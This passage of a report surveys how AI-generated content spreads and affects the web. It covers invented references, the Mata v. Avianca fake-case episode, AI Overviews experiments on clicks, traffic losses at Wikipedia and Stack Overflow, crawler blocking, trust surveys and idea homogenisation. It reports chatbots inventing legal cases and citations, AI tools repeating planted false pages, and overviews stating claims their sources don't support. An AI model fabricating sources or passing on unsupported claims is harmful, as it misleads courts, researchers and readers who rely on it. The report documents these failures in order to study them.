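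There are also signs that invented references are reused. Google Scholar creates entries for works it knows only from other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that match no real publication. Some authors may have copied an invented reference from an earlier paper, or models may have invented the same plausible title more than once. Either way, repeated citations make invented references harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented title cited by enough papers would pass their check.

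### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an unusually well-documented American case, a lawyer filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge imposed sanctions on 22 June 2023. The judge attached one of the fake opinions, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his order, with a watermark against citing it.

Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then imported the full text of the fake opinion along with the order. They added links to the citations inside it, which led to other fake cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Within days, both companies had replaced the opinion's text with an image and added disclaimers. By June 2026, other courts had cited the judge's order more than 260 times, but only one had cited "Varghese", also to describe the danger of invented cases.

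Fake citations in general have become far more common. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions about them, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The list had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Some of this growth may reflect judges checking citations more carefully. UNC Law Library notes that the list can include only cases where someone was caught and the court wrote about it.

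### Who noticed, and how far corrections reached

| Invention | Who noticed | What failed | How far the correction reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Perspectives" update | A specialist in the subject | Blog editing, AI tools' choice of sources | AI answers still repeated it in April 2026 |
| Ray's and Germain's pages | The people who planted them | AI tools accepted one unsupported page | Ray deleted hers, but copies had spread |
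| Bixonimania | The researcher who invented it | AI tools' choice of sources, preprint screening, peer review | Retraction after 16 months, withdrawal of a preprint after 23 |
| References in papers | Auditors with indexes of real works | Authors' checks, moderation, peer review | Almost none of the papers in Topaz's audit |
| "Varghese" | Opposing lawyers and the judge | The lawyer's checks, then automatic import | Both main databases, within days |

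"Varghese" ended best because the opposing side had a strong reason to look up every case, and because two companies could correct the databases that most American lawyers use. Nobody has similar control over marketing blogs. A journal can't remove a reference that other authors have already copied, even if it retracts its own paper.

These cases show that inventions can reach places where people or machines look for facts, but we can infer little from their number about how often that happens. Ray, Germain and Notopoulos planted four pages, including the one about hula-hooping police, and three worked. But someone whose planted page is ignored has little to write about, so failures are probably missing from the record. Deliberate tests also can't show how often accidental inventions spread. To measure that, researchers would have to collect a large sample of invented claims soon after publication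 and follow all of them, including those that nobody repeats. Laboratory experiments on recirculation do follow every claim, but under conditions the researchers chose.

Of the cases here, only references have a known total from which to calculate a rate, and even then the two estimates for biomedical papers differ by a factor of more than 40. The traced cases also favour inventions that somebody could recognise. Ray knew Google's usual practices, and the lawyers in *Mata* could search for the missing opinions. A wrong birthday for a little-known scientist could spread in the same way for years without reaching a reader who knew it was wrong.

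None of these cases documents the last step, in which a model learns an invention during training and later repeats it without searching the web. To establish that, researchers would need to pick an invention whose first appearance they could date, then ask models trained before and after that date about it with web search turned off. Bixonimania would have suited such a test until the press coverage in April 2026, because models trained since then may also have learned that it was a hoax.

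## Field experiments and traffic data on the sites that supply information

AI search answers depend on other people's web pages, but may reduce the supply of them. The fear is that when people read an answer instead of visiting the sites behind it, those sites lose income and contributors. Some would then publish less or close their pages to AI companies, and later answers would have to draw on weaker sources.

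Economic models show that a decline of this kind is possible under certain assumptions. Field experiments and traffic records can test whether each step happens, and so far the evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the late ones.

| Step | Status | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers replace visits | Measured | A randomised experiment, and comparisons between language editions of Wikipedia |
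| Sites lose income | Partly measured | Traffic figures and typical advertising rates, but not publishers' accounts |
| Sites lose contributors | Partly measured | Falling questions and registrations, which also have other causes |
| Sites close their pages to AI | Partly measured | Counts of sites that block crawlers, but little on their reasons |
| Sites publish less | Inferred | Indirect evidence that writers respond to the size of their audience |
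| Later answers have weaker sources | Inferred | Differences in what AI tools cite when publishers block them |

### Clicks with and without an overview

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) randomly assigned who would see AI Overviews. Without random assignment, comparing searches with and without an overview would be misleading, because Google tends to show overviews for questions with short answers, and people may click less after such searches even without an overview.

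The participants were 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 396 of them, Google looked as usual. For 374, the extension removed any AI overview and moved the remaining results up to fill the gap. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search page. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

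The paper first appeared in April. PPC Land reports figures from the June revision, which excluded some participants, including 19 who rated search results for Google. The table covers only searches for which Google would have shown an overview.

| Version | Clicks per search, overview shown | Clicks per search, overview hidden | Searches without a click, shown | Searches without a click, hidden |
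|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 72% | 54% |
| June 2026 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 73% | 54% |

"Clicks" here means unpaid visits to outside websites, including visits through links in the overview itself. Agarwal and Sen report that overviews reduced clicks by 39.8% and increased searches without a click by 34.5% (38% and 33% in the paper's first version). Both percentages are relative to the group with hidden overviews. Relative to ordinary Google, hiding overviews raised clicks by about two thirds, which sounds like a larger effect but is the same result.

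On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as one would expect if the overviews caused the difference. Neither ad clicks nor the number of searches changed, so people weren't making up for the lost visits by searching more.

The 39.8% applies only to searches with an overview, which made up about 41% of the total. Across all searches in the April version, people made 0.64 clicks without overviews and 0.52 with them, a fall of 19%. The 19% figure is probably more useful for a typical website.

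The loss came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Overviews further down had no measurable effect. Google chooses the position, though, so searches with an overview at the top may differ from the rest in other ways. The top-ranked ordinary result lost the most, getting 0.12 clicks per search instead of 0.23. Agarwal and Sen write in ProMarket that links inside overviews did little to make up for the loss, since they supplied only about 8% of all clicks.

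In their pre-registration for *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) planned for about 1,500 participants, but they also calculated that 125 per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points, so the smaller final sample is not much of a weakness. A more serious limit is that the experiment didn't cover phones, where an overview can fill the whole screen. It also doesn't show how publishers respond to overviews, because hiding them from a few hundred people doesn't change what anyone publishes.

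Participants in the AI Mode group made only 0.36 clicks per search, even though a whole conversation counted as one search. Many of them dropped out or bypassed the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat the result as exploratory.

### Google's case, and what readers gain

Google says that overviews send websites "higher-quality clicks" from people who are more interested in what they find. If so, the visits that sites lose would mostly be ones worth little to them. Agarwal and Sen checked how often people went back to the results page, how often they left within ten seconds, and how long they stayed. According to PPC Land, none of these differed between the groups. By these crude measures, the lost visits seem to have been about as valuable as the remaining ones.

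Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, said in May 2025 that "from our point of view the web is thriving". The web as a whole could be thriving even while sites that answer factual questions lose visitors. Google has also criticised earlier studies of clicks for their methods and choice of searches. Many of those studies did compare different searches or different periods, but the objection doesn't apply to a randomised experiment.

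The strongest argument for overviews is that they save people time. A person who wants to know when a museum opened loses nothing by getting the date from an overview instead of a page with advertisements. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, also say that lost traffic doesn't by itself mean society is worse off.

Agarwal and Sen found no sign of this benefit in their final survey. Both groups rated Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction and for information quality, and hiding overviews didn't make information seem harder to find. But the survey asked about Google in general, and most searches had no overview in either group, so saving a few seconds on the rest might not change anyone's rating. People could also have scrolled past the overview and often didn't, which suggests that they found it good enough. That doesn't show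 the overviews were accurate, since they often contain claims that the cited pages don't support.

### Wikipedia's readers

Wikipedia publishes its traffic data, which makes it the easiest large site to study. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared traffic to English articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages, before and after overviews launched in the United States in 2024. They used the other languages to estimate how much traffic the English articles would have received without overviews.

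The first version of their paper, from February 2026, put the loss at about 15%, and other researchers still cite that figure. The comparison group was the Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese editions. The paper's averages show why the estimate was fragile. English articles fell from 1,458 to 1,216 views a day, and by a rough calculation the comparison articles fell from 153 to 133. The researchers subtracted one fall from the other:

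(242 − 21) ÷ 1,458 ≈ 15%

This assumes that without overviews, a large English article would have lost the same *number* of views as a small Hindi one. If one assumes instead that it would have lost the same *percentage*, the result is quite different:

1 − (1,216 ÷ 1,458) ÷ (133 ÷ 153) ≈ 4%

The revised paper uses a proportional model, counts only visits from search engines, and compares English with German and French, using about half a million articles in each comparison. Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month. Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

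Even the revised estimate depends on the choice of comparison language. A comparison with the Japanese edition over a shorter period gives a fall of 16.5%, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat this as evidence only of the effect's direction, because that edition has a very different audience. The result is also no longer statistically significant after allowing for unrelated shifts around half as large as the biggest one before the launch. The best available estimate is therefore an imprecise loss of about 5%.

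A 5% loss is compatible with the 40% cut in the click experiment because English Wikipedia has readers all over the world, and many of their searches in this period produced no overview. If overviews cut clicks by 40% wherever they appeared, affecting about one in eight of Wikipedia's search visits would be enough to produce a 5% loss.

The estimate covers only the effect of overviews. According to the Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% from the same months of 2024, and attributed the fall to generative AI and AI search summaries. The 8% figure compares two periods, so it also includes the effects of everything else that changed between them.

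Some of the decline is older than language models. Villa (2026), in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, sampled 5,000 important articles in eight languages and found views had fallen by 26% since 2016–2019. Mathematics, physical sciences and technology lost between 43% and 85% of their views, while biographies and geography declined much less. The order of topics was nearly the same in every language. Villa thinks language models are probably the largest cause, but also names social media, apps and changes at Google. English articles declined least, although one might expect English speakers to have had the most exposure to AI.

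### From fewer readers to fewer contributors

Wikipedia recruits its editors from its readers. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation estimates that about 1.5 billion people read its sites each month and about 273,000 edit them, or roughly one reader in 5,500. Nearly 90% of visitors have historically come through Google, and the plan describes this traffic as in "structural decline". In a March bulletin, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) wrote that the drop in readers was already affecting new accounts and contributions.

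The long-run figures make that harder to confirm. Henner (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, reports that new registrations fell 36%, from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the number of edits rose 37%. Registrations were falling for years before ChatGPT. Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire" and blames a broader shift in how younger people find information. Editing hasn't declined so far, but with fewer newcomers it relies more on existing editors, who will eventually stop.

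A 5% loss of readers also needn't mean a 5% loss of editors, because someone who wanted a single date and got it from an overview was probably less likely than average to become an editor.

There is better evidence that writers care about having an audience. After mainland China blocked Chinese Wikipedia in 2005, contributors outside the mainland could still edit, but they cut their contributions by more than 40% (Zhang and Zhu 2011). However, they had suddenly lost most of their audience and many fellow editors, so we can't infer how they would respond to gradually losing 5% of their audience.

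Contributions to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, have clearly fallen. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) reports a finding by Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) that there were 25% fewer questions within six months of ChatGPT's release. Programmers who ask a chatbot instead get an answer that nobody else can find, so the site loses the question, the answer and any later corrections.

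ChatGPT is a plausible main cause because the drop was fast and came right after its release. But Stack Overflow was already losing activity, many common questions had already been answered, and newcomers had long complained about strict moderators. Technology companies were also laying off programmers. To account for these other explanations, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared the site with Russian and Chinese equivalents, where fewer people had access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early ChatGPT was less useful. Those comparisons rule out causes that affected all programmers or all forums, but not a problem specific to Stack Overflow.

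How much the loss matters depends on which questions people stopped posting. The site lost little if they were mostly duplicates, but if they were about new software, later models have lost some of the best training material.

Reddit, a large discussion site, provides evidence in the other direction. Google's overviews don't cite Reddit's sexually explicit communities, so Zhang and colleagues compared the rest of the site with those. After Google extended overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose by 12.0% relative to the explicit ones, and the number of commenters rose by 12.4% on the same basis. The number of new posts did not clearly change.

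Explicit communities are an odd comparison group, and anything else that affected only one kind of community would distort the result. Some of the additional comments may also have come from machines. Still, the effect on comments was 2.3 times larger in communities devoted to opinions and experiences than in those devoted to facts, which makes sense. A summary can replace a page that names the capital of France, but someone wondering what it is like to live in Paris may want to read the whole discussion. This advantage largely disappeared after Google introduced AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving Google.

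The sites most at risk are therefore the ones that supply checkable facts, and AI answers depend most on these sites for accuracy.

### Publishers' income

In an audit of the claims in Google's overviews, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that at least 50.6% of the cited pages carried display advertising, so those pages lose revenue when they lose visits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate from typical advertising rates that a site earns between $9 and $31 per thousand page views, or about one to three cents per visit. At those rates, if Wikipedia carried advertising, it would lose between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month from its lost search visits.

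That is an illustration, not a measurement of anyone's income, and Agarwal and Sen didn't measure revenue either. Publishers also use visits to sell subscriptions and get readers into the habit of coming back, which advertising rates don't capture.

Publishers often report falls in traffic much larger than overviews alone could explain. Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) cites estimates by the data firm Similarweb that traffic fell in a year by about 30% at CNN and around 40% at Business Insider and HuffPost. But search supplies only 20% to 40% of referral traffic at most major publishers, according to Search Engine Journal. If overviews removed 19% of visits from search, a publisher would lose about 4% to 8% of its referral traffic. The earlier year also included an American presidential campaign, which attracts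 readers to news sites.

This calculation may understate the loss at sites that depend mainly on factual questions, such as guides and reference works. Websites also lose visits when people use chatbots instead of searching. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Padilla and others in which people who adopted language models made roughly 20% fewer searches, and smaller websites suffered most of the resulting losses. Gholami and others, however, found that adopters visited a wider range of websites.

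Licence payments could replace some of the lost income. The Wikimedia Foundation now has paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, according to *Mining the commons*, and several large news publishers have sold licences to AI companies. But Agarwal and Sen point out in ProMarket that small publishers lack the bargaining power to get such deals, so payments may concentrate among companies that are already strong. A local newspaper will probably get no payment. A licence also doesn't bring a site subscribers or editors.

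### Which sites block AI crawlers

A website can list the crawlers it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt. The file is only a request, but many crawlers respect it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the files of reputable news sites with those of known misinformation sites. About 60% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with about 9% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so was 23% in September 2023.

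Reliable news sites block far more often than unreliable ones. This isn't surprising, since newspapers sell their content, while propagandists want theirs copied as widely as possible. It is less clear whether the gap extends beyond news. Content farms that depend on search traffic may also object to losing it, and millions of small sites are hard to classify as reliable or unreliable.

Sites may block AI crawlers for reasons other than lost visits. Publishers may object to unpaid use of their work, or may want a stronger position in licence negotiations. Crawlers are also expensive to serve. According to *Mining the commons*, Wikimedia's bandwidth for downloading multimedia files has grown by 50% since January 2024, and scraper bots account for 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. The counts of blocking sites therefore show that part of the web is closing to AI, but they only partly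 show why.

Google's overviews are a special case because blocking Gemini doesn't keep a site out of them. Stronach reports in *Study* that Google will test new publisher controls in Britain before introducing them worldwide. Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer who campaigns for publishers, objects that the controls don't include payment.

Agarwal and Sen raise a more basic objection to relying on an opt-out. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can still write an overview from other pages, so readers still have less reason to click. The newspaper loses the citation without getting its visitors back. An opt-out might work if most publishers covering a subject withdrew together, but each would do better by staying in while the others left.

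### Whether later answers get worse

If reliable publishers withdraw and unreliable ones don't, AI answers will probably cite worse sources. There is a hint of this in Grossman and colleagues' audit, where Gemini, which many popular publishers block, cited somewhat less credible sources than Google's ordinary results did. But Gemini also selects its sources differently, so blocking may not be the reason. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that better sources don't reliably produce better-supported answers.

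Nobody has yet tracked a group of sites to see whether losing visits leads them to publish less, and whether AI answers then get worse. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan say they don't estimate this longer-run response. Researchers could use the staggered launch of overviews again, this time to compare how much sites published in countries that got overviews early and late, and then test AI answers on the subjects that lost coverage. Improvements in the models would complicate that test, because a better model can give better answers from worse pages.

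Old pages will also hide the damage for a long time on subjects that seldom change. It would show up first in answers about new events, new products and local affairs, where an accurate page exists only if somebody has a reason to write it.

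## Surveys and experiments on trust and the variety of ideas

AI answers can also harm people who never read a particular falsehood, if they stop believing accurate sources or encounter a narrower range of ideas. The evidence on trust comes mostly from surveys, while the evidence on variety comes mostly from experiments and comparisons of texts.

### Who gets facts and news from AI

Many more people use AI to look things up than to follow the news. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. Of these, 42% said they used chatbots to search for information and 13% to get news, while 60% said they read the AI summaries above search results. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that by August, 59% said they came across such summaries often or extremely often, up from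 45% in 2025. She notes that people may just be noticing them more.

Estimates of how many people get news from chatbots depend heavily on how the question is worded. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 15% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Including those who answered "rarely" raises the shares to 35% and 25%. Yet in February 2026, only 13% said yes when asked whether they ever used chatbots to get news. Use is very unlikely to have halved and then nearly tripled within a year. Someone who once asked ChatGPT about an election may tick "rarely" on a scale but answer no to a yes-or-no question.

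The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) is based on a survey of 97,520 people in 48 countries and territories. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% overall but did not rise in the United States. The growth in Haner's figures may have come after this survey, which took place early in the year, or the difference may again be due to wording.

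### How far people trust it, and whether they check

In the same survey, 37% of people said they trusted most news most of the time, and 20% trusted news from AI chatbots. The 20% figure mostly reflects the views of people with little experience of chatbots. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 44% of users trusted such news, compared with 17% of non-users. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, 45% told Gottfried and colleagues that doubts about accuracy were a major reason, but more cited a lack of interest (60%) or worries about personal data (54%).

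Trust in chatbots and use of them are also correlated across countries. People may use chatbots because they trust them, or trust them because the answers have seemed good. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or randomly choose who gets access.

Of Americans who ever get news from chatbots, 57% told Haner's colleagues that they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. In 2025, only 24% of such users found it easy to tell what was true, according to the Pew Research Center. These answers reflect users' suspicions and leave out errors that nobody noticed.

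Many users say they check sources. In the Digital News Report, 42% of people who get news from chatbots said they always or often click through to the original. The chapter on chatbots gives 4%, but as a share of everyone surveyed, the large majority of whom don't get news this way. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) asked people in six countries about AI search answers. Half of those who saw them trusted them, a third said they consistently clicked on the sources, and 28% rarely or never did. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a British survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked on links. The survey was for a publishers' trade body, which has an interest in the result.

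People seem to check sources less diligently than they report in surveys. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, nearly three quarters of searches with an AI Overview ended without a click. This is compatible with the surveys, since someone can click often and still skip most links, but people probably remember the times they checked better than the times they didn't.

Links may even do harm if nobody opens them. Aral and colleagues report that, in an earlier experiment of theirs, people trusted AI search answers more when the answers included references, even wrong or invented ones. The effect was larger among people with less education.

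### The liar's dividend

In 2019 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron argued that convincing fakes would also help people with something to hide. Once the public knows that evidence can be fabricated, a politician caught on tape can call the tape a fake. They named this benefit the "liar's dividend".

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read or watched a real report of an offensive remark by one of four politicians, two from each party. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the report as fake. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another the politician blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The table gives the change in support,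 in standard deviations, compared with a politician who stayed silent.

| Statement | Report in text (four experiments) | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can tell what is true" | +0.17 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| "My opponents are behind this" | +0.21 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

Politicians can meaningfully reduce opposition by falsely claiming that a text report about them is fake. In the first experiment, 44% of people opposed a politician who stayed silent, but only 32% to 34% opposed one who claimed the report was fake. Opposition fell even among supporters of the other party. The false claim failed in three of four tests when the report was a video.

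It is less clear that awareness of fakes produces the liar's dividend. In one experiment, politicians gained 0.10 standard deviations more support by falsely claiming a story was fake than by apologizing. The advantage over a plain denial was only 0.06, which could be chance, and politicians used plain denials long before deepfakes existed. The evidence on whether the false claim changes what people believe is also mixed. When participants were asked directly whether the politician had made the remark, the share who thought so fell from 44% to about 36%, but vaguer questions in earlier experiments showed no clear change. The false claim didn't reduce trust in the media compared with staying silent. In one experiment, a fact-check removed most of the politician's gain.

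The result for video may be out of date. The last experiments took place in November 2022, when few people could make a realistic fake video. Now that many can, viewers have more reason to believe a false claim that a real video is AI-generated. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers could remind some participants how good the fakes have become before showing them the denial.

### Warnings that spill over onto the truth

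Warnings about fakes can make people doubt real information, and liars can exploit that doubt. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found in 2022 that telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve real political videos but no better at spotting altered ones. In 2024 Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These measures reduced belief in both false and true claims. Altay and Gilardi's "AI-generated" labels also reduced belief in true claims. This side effect seems avoidable, since Guo and colleagues' briefing on persuasion strategies left belief in true claims unchanged.

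Readers who come to doubt the news more can still make more use of good sources. In a field experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper, Campante and colleagues (2025) showed a randomly chosen group of its readers how hard it is to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. Those readers became more worried about misinformation and trusted the news less, including the *Süddeutsche* itself. Yet their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5%, and five months later their subscription rate was 1.1% higher, which meant about a third fewer cancellations.

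Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. When fakes become common, a reader may trust every source less but value the most reliable one more, because the gap between it and the others has grown. The readers they studied already had a newspaper they liked, though, and someone without one might respond to the same lesson by giving up on news altogether.

### Whether falling trust is a mistake

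The share of people who trust most news has fallen to 37%, the lowest since the Reuters Institute began asking in 2015, after three years at 40%. The Reuters Institute points to political turmoil, attacks on journalists and a shift towards less trusted channels, so AI probably doesn't explain most of the fall. Trust in the best-known outlets has held up better.

Such a shift can lower overall trust even if nobody changes their mind about any source. If people trust established outlets 30 points more than social media, moving a tenth of their reading from established outlets to social media lowers the average by 3 points. But that would be a very fast change for one year, since the share of people who name social media and video networks as their main source of news took five years to rise by 8 points.

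Some loss of trust is also justified. Suppose that for every 99 genuine videos of politicians disgracing themselves there is one fake. If fakes become ten times as common, a viewer who knows nothing else should be about 91% sure that a given video is real, down from 99%. Dismissing the video outright would be a much bigger mistake than staying at 99%.

A sensible reader would therefore lower their trust most where fakes are most likely, such as in a clip from an unknown account. Survey questions about "most news" don't measure whether people do this. A general level of trust in AI is also hard to judge, because Google's overviews got 91% of trivia questions right in Oumi's test, while journalists found significant problems in 45% of chatbots' answers about news. The 20% who trust chatbots' news may be too trusting, even if people who reject every AI answer are too sceptical. The experiment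 on references is stronger evidence that people misplace their trust, because trust rose in response to links that gave no real support.

### Better stories that resemble each other

Help from a model can improve each person's work while making everyone's work more alike. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, about 300 people wrote very short stories, and some could ask GPT-4 for ideas. Judges rated stories about 8% more novel when the writer could get up to five ideas from GPT-4 than when the writer worked alone. The least creative writers gained the most. But stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another. Each writer has good reason to take the help, but readers who want variety have less to choose from.

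Padmakumar and He (2024) had people write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made the essays more alike, mainly through the sentences it contributed. The parts people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. Post-training, which developers can change, therefore seems to be at least partly responsible for the similarity.

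Using a different chatbot may not add much variety. Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time, and most answers were versions of time as a river or a weaver.

### Counting distinct claims

Stories can resemble each other without any loss of knowledge, so a test of factual variety has to look at claims. Wright and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics connected with 12 countries, using 200 phrasings based on real conversations. They split the answers into individual claims and grouped the claims that had the same meaning. They then used a measure that ecologists use for the variety of species. If p is the share of claims that fall into a given group, then

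effective number of claims = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Four equally common claims give a score of 4. If one claim makes up 85% of the total and three others make up 5% each, the score is only about 1.8, because a reader would mostly see the same claim. Longer texts contain more claims, so a fair comparison has to adjust for length.

Nearly all the models gave a narrower range of claims than a basic web search. Newer models tended to give more variety than older ones, larger models gave less than smaller ones, and retrieval-augmented generation increased variety. The measure doesn't account for accuracy, so ten pages with ten different wrong birthdays would score higher than a model that always gave the right one.

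Aral and colleagues compared Google's AI Overviews with its ordinary results and found less variety in the overviews for every category of search. They turned each sentence or bullet point of an overview into an embedding, and did the same with each text snippet on the first page of results. Variety is then the average, over all pairs, of

1 − cosine similarity

where cosine similarity is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction. This measures how different the pieces are, but not how many facts they contain. Two unrelated sentences would score higher than a long list of separate facts about one museum. A model also writes the sentences of an overview to fit together, whereas the snippets come from different pages by different people. Some gap would therefore appear even if both contained the same facts. Wright and colleagues' count is better evidence of a loss of knowledge,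 although it pools answers to many phrasings and so doesn't describe what one user sees.

### Whose knowledge drops out

Convergence is harmless when a question has one right answer, such as how long boiled eggs keep. It does more damage to local knowledge and on questions where informed people disagree.

Wright and colleagues found that the models' claims about particular countries matched the English Wikipedia better than the edition in the local language. People who ask about their own country may therefore get an outsider's account of it. Retrieval helped with some countries more than others, perhaps because less is available to retrieve about some of them. Aral and colleagues found that overviews linked to the 1,000 most popular websites more often than ordinary results did, and to less popular sites less often, which puts small publishers at a disadvantage. All their searches were in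 English, so they can't say whether answers in other languages draw on more local sources.

The same pull affects what people write about themselves. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival, with or without a model's suggestions. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than the Indians and moved the Indians' writing towards American styles. For food and festivals, the model tended to suggest pizza and Christmas. Such texts could end up in later training data if their writers publish them.
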